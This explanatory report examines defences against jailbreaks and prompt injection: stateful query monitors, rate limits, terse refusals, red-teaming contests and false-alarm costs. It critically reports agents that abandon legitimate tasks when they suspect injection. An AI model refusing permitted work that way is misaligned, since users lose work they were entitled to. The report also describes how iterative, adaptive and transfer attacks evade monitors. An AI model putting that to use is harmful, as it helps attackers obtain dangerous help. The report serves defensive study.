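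Training can cause the same problem. He and colleagues note that an agent rewarded only for the final outcome may learn to stop working whenever it reads something suspicious. Stopping is the right response to a jailbreak, because the request itself is harmful. In a prompt injection, however, the user's request is legitimate, so an agent that abandons the task fails the user even though it also stops the attack.

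*PIPETTE* tries to avoid this by giving the model feedback on individual words and actions instead of one score for the whole task. Without an attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining. GPT-Red's defenders earned rewards for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and says the model's normal abilities didn't suffer, but its announcement gives no numbers for this.

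### Figures for the newest models

Developers now publish robustness scores for new models. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these percentages are shares of attacks, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeds, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. Indirect attacks matter more for agents that read other people's web pages and emails.

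The 97.13% can't be compared with the rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Argon. Their attacker, another copy of the same model, adapted to the target and had up to 150 attempts per scenario. It hijacked the target in 13% of scenarios. Without knowing whether the attacks adapted and how many attempts they had, readers can't tell from a percentage whether the model was very secure or the test was easy.

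Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives independent figures for the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models for the leading developers. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. The attacks come from the company's public contests, so many probably predate these models, which came out in November 2026. An attacker who worked directly on either model would likely succeed more often.

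### What a public contest adds

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection, and new scenarios appeared every week until November 2. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the rules require a human participant to drive each agent under test. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't is barred from this and later contests.

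Human contestants don't share weights or a training history, so they are less likely than a single attacker model to get stuck on the same few strategies. The best performer in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims that people from different cultures and languages find attacks that a developer's own team would miss. The company makes money from this claim, but an earlier contest lends it some support. There, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that every model was broken.

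Contests are getting harder to run, however. In 2024, contestants broke some open models within minutes and could usually break the best commercial ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers have since made their models much more robust, and that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Fewer people are therefore able and willing to do it. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract more, and Fredrikson thinks a student with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

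## Detecting and limiting repeated attempts

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke judge each message or task separately, but a refinement attack is easier to recognise from a series of prompts. PAIR and TAP usually send dozens of related prompts for one goal, and nearly all of them fail because the search stops at the first success. A defender who compares the prompts can notice the search even if no single prompt looks alarming, and may be able to stop it before a prompt succeeds.

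Researchers call a check stateless if it looks only at the current query, and stateful if it also uses a record of earlier ones. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, write the two kinds as

$$C(x_t)\in\{0,1\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_s(x_t,S_{t-1})\in\{0,1\}, \quad S_t=U(S_{t-1},x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current query, 1 means that the system rejects it, $S$ is the record, and $U$ is the rule for updating the record. Stateful detection means using such a record to find an attack while it is still under way.

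### Image classifiers

The idea comes from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). Their detector converts each submitted picture into a short numerical code, so that similar pictures get similar codes. It then finds the 50 closest codes from the same account's earlier pictures and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new code is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the service closes the account and the attacker has to open another.

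Chen and colleagues tested their detector on two label-only attacks, one by Ilyas and colleagues and one by Brendel and colleagues. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the Ilyas attack triggered an average of 6,377 alarms per success and the Brendel attack 288, so an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. The alarms came once every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks against their own detector, and the most effective succeeded 76% of the time but still caused 97 alarms. Detection therefore made the attacks more expensive without preventing them, and the added expense depends on the price of a new account.

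The 0.1% false-alarm rate assumes that honest users send unrelated pictures. Someone uploading successive frames of a video would probably trigger the detector far more often. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is inherent, because a looser definition of "similar" flags more honest users as well as more attacks. The paper also derives upper limits on the detection rates that a broad class of these detectors can reach.

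Image detectors also have an advantage over text detectors because an attack on an image has to keep its changes small, whereas a jailbreak prompt doesn't have to stay close to any original wording. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack beat the paper's detector only by adding so much noise that the result was useless.

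### Language models

Sabolić and colleagues list further difficulties in detecting repeated attempts with text prompts. The detector has to compare prompts by meaning, because an attacker can reword them freely. Honest users also send many similar requests, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. Since an attacker may have several accounts, the record has to cover all users' prompts.

A narrower clue is a prompt's similarity to one the system has already refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls a run of near-duplicate rejected prompts a strong sign of iterative jailbreaking. Honest people rephrase refused requests too, especially if the refusal was a mistake, but they seldom do it dozens of times.

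Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related conversations across all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its conversations together. They focused mainly on cyberattacks split into harmless-looking pieces. They compared their monitor with a standard one that sees one conversation at a time, and counted an attack as caught if a monitor blocked any part of it.

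| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is moderate, and the false alarms are a serious problem. With 100 honest conversations for every attack conversation, a stream with 272 attacks has 27,200 honest conversations, and refusing 1.47% of those turns away about 400. Honest users outnumber attackers by much more than 100 to 1 on a commercial service, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew.

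Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months under more than 1,100 user names. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same prompts after switching accounts. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The monitor also flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, which is encouraging for catching PAIR because it sends every prompt in a new conversation.

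The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack got past leading filters but triggered many flags in the process, so it recommends monitoring across batches of queries. Sabolić and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, tested this kind of monitoring with a version of Brown's design. PAIR succeeded on 80% of 35 harmful goals against a filter that judged each query separately, but on only three (9%) when they added the stateful monitor. The success rate of the Institute's own attack fell from 77% to zero.

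In these tests, an attack succeeded if the filter let the harmful request through, whether or not a model would have answered it. The runs also contained no legitimate traffic that could have hidden the attack's queries. More importantly, neither attack had been adapted to the monitor. When Sabolić and colleagues used attacks designed against it, success rates rose as high as 100%. The 9% result is good evidence that a stateful monitor stops standard PAIR, but not that it would stop a determined expert.

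Once the monitor blocks a group of queries, it refuses every later query that falls into the group, so it can also refuse honest questions on the same subject.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one query can affect most users over time. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries, independently of one another. A user who sends 1,000 queries has a

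$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one false flag. A service that closed accounts at the first flag would soon lose most of its regular customers.

Waiting for several flags before acting helps a great deal. The next table compares this user with an attacker who sends 24 queries, about the average number PAIR used when it succeeded against GPT-4. The example uses an invented figure of 30% for the share of the attacker's queries that the filter flags.

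| Flags needed before the service acts | Chance that the honest user reaches it | Chance that the attacker reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 89% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 15% |

If a service with a million such users and 100 attackers acted against accounts after five flags, it would act against about 3,600 honest users and 89 attackers, so nearly 98% of the affected accounts would be innocent. That might be acceptable if the action is a closer look, but not if it is a permanent ban.

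In Anthropic's newer classifiers, a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore raise more false alarms without annoying users.

The example also makes the filter look better than it is, because false flags aren't spread evenly across users. If 2% of a security researcher's legitimate queries look suspicious, she can expect 20 flags in 1,000 queries and has a better than 99% chance of reaching even the ten-flag threshold. Raising the threshold protects ordinary users much better than people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

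### Counting flags and reviewing accounts

Commercial providers already count flagged requests. OpenAI's developer documentation describes checks, introduced with GPT-5, for dangerous biological and chemical requests. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of everyone on the same app.

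A seven-day deadline is far too long to interrupt an attack that takes a few dozen queries, so it mainly limits what the attacker can do next. OpenAI can also act faster, since a high-confidence violation leads to a complete block for that user. But the company says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which makes a mistaken block a serious problem.

Other checks run after the model has responded. In 2025, Anthropic said it used more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Offline classifiers can take longer over each conversation because no user is waiting for the result, but they can't prevent the first harmful response.

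Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives partial evidence of how often the company bans accounts by mistake. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of wrongful bans probably lies between the two. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 11% too high, while many wrongly banned users may never appeal, which would make 0.4% too low. The figures also cover much more than jailbreaking, including bans for signing up from an unsupported country.

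Security researchers bear much of the burden of these checks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that the system may flag legitimate research and defensive work. The system can suspend access while the company reviews the activity, and users who can't wait out the seven-day period have to contact support. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that this can inconvenience honest users.

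Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems, because the text of a request doesn't show whether the user has permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to solve this outside the filter. OpenAI runs a programme that gives approved users wider access, and Anthropic takes reports of possible jailbreaks through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Such approval works better for established firms than for an independent researcher who has just noticed something odd.

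### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It doesn't require checking what the queries contain, but it slows attacks that need many queries far more than those that need few. Chen and colleagues mention a limit of 1,800 queries a minute on one of Google's image services. At that rate, the 2.7 million queries of Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack would take 25 hours, while a full PAIR search of 90 queries would take three seconds.

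A limit of ten queries an hour would stretch the PAIR search to nine hours, but it would make the service useless for programmers and for companies running AI agents. General rate limits are therefore more useful against Best-of-N and other methods that need thousands of attempts. Limiting the number of *flagged* queries is a better way to slow down PAIR, since most honest users rarely reach such a limit, though it is only as accurate as the filter that flags the queries.

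### Saying less in refusals

A refusal that explains which part of a request caused the problem helps both honest users and attacker models rephrase it. The defender can instead report only that the system blocked the message. The UK AI Security Institute says this stops most earlier automated attacks, because they depend on confidence scores, gradients or written replies.

In experiments by Sabolić and colleagues, a version of PAIR that received only whether the filter had blocked each query still succeeded on 80% of goals without the stateful monitor. It could send up to 9,600 queries per goal, over a hundred times the limit in the original PAIR paper. The two papers' targets were too different for this ratio to measure the value of feedback, but the result suggests that terse refusals are a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying.

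Defenses that limit what an attacker learns from each reply work better when combined with stateful detection. The attacker needs more queries, and each extra query gives the monitor another chance to detect the search. Once the monitor has blocked a whole group of related prompts, the attacker gets the same answer to all of them and can't tell whether a revision was an improvement.

If a service bans an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban, and calculate that one delay schedule would give the attacker at most 10% more queries.

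This secrecy is frustrating for honest users. Someone who gets a bare error can't tell whether they broke a rule, triggered a faulty filter or hit a technical fault, so they have little to go on when writing an appeal. OpenAI is fairly open with its business customers and sends them a specific error code and a warning.

### Keeping the records

Stateful detection requires a record of earlier queries. The 2019 image detector stored only a short code for each picture, which reduced the privacy risk and the storage cost (at most 14 cents per user per month). The newer text monitors need the prompts themselves, because a language model has to read the suspicious ones together.

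This requirement led to a dispute between AI companies and their customers in 2026. Many businesses have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage. It argued that some attacks, such as Best-of-N, become visible only across several requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business.

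In August, OpenAI proposed a compromise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The data stays on the customer's own storage, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with the customer holding the keys. Automated checks look for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much the extra privacy reduces safety. In September, Anthropic dropped its own data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

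Records can also go missing by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged messages on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. The setting was in place from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. Finding any misuse afterwards would have required searching the raw transcripts.

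### Searches that take place elsewhere

Even with perfect records, a provider can detect only the attempts sent to it. In a transfer attack, the failed attempts go to a different model, often another company's. Chao and colleagues found that 44%, or about 21, of the 48 PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 also worked on Google's Gemini, while none worked on Claude 2.

Running PAIR directly against Gemini succeeded on more goals, 73 out of 100, but took an average of 23.5 queries per success. The transferred prompts needed one query each. Google's logs would have shown a single message for each goal, with no earlier failed attempts, while OpenAI's logs would have contained the evidence of the search. A quarter of the prompts found on Vicuna also worked on Gemini. Anyone can run Vicuna on their own computer, so if the attacker had searched there, no provider would have had a record of it.

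The Claude 2 result is weaker evidence against transfer than it appears, because the model was hard for PAIR to break wherever the prompts came from. PAIR had also failed on every goal when it attacked Claude 2 directly.

Chen and colleagues recognised in 2019 that their detector can't catch attacks prepared offline, so they combined it with a classifier trained to resist transferred attacks. Under one such attack, this classifier's error rate was 14.4%, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary one. But its error rate on normal pictures was also higher, at 14.6% instead of 7.8%. A chatbot provider faces a similar choice when a finished jailbreak arrives as a single message, because only the model's own training and filters that judge one exchange at a time can stop it.
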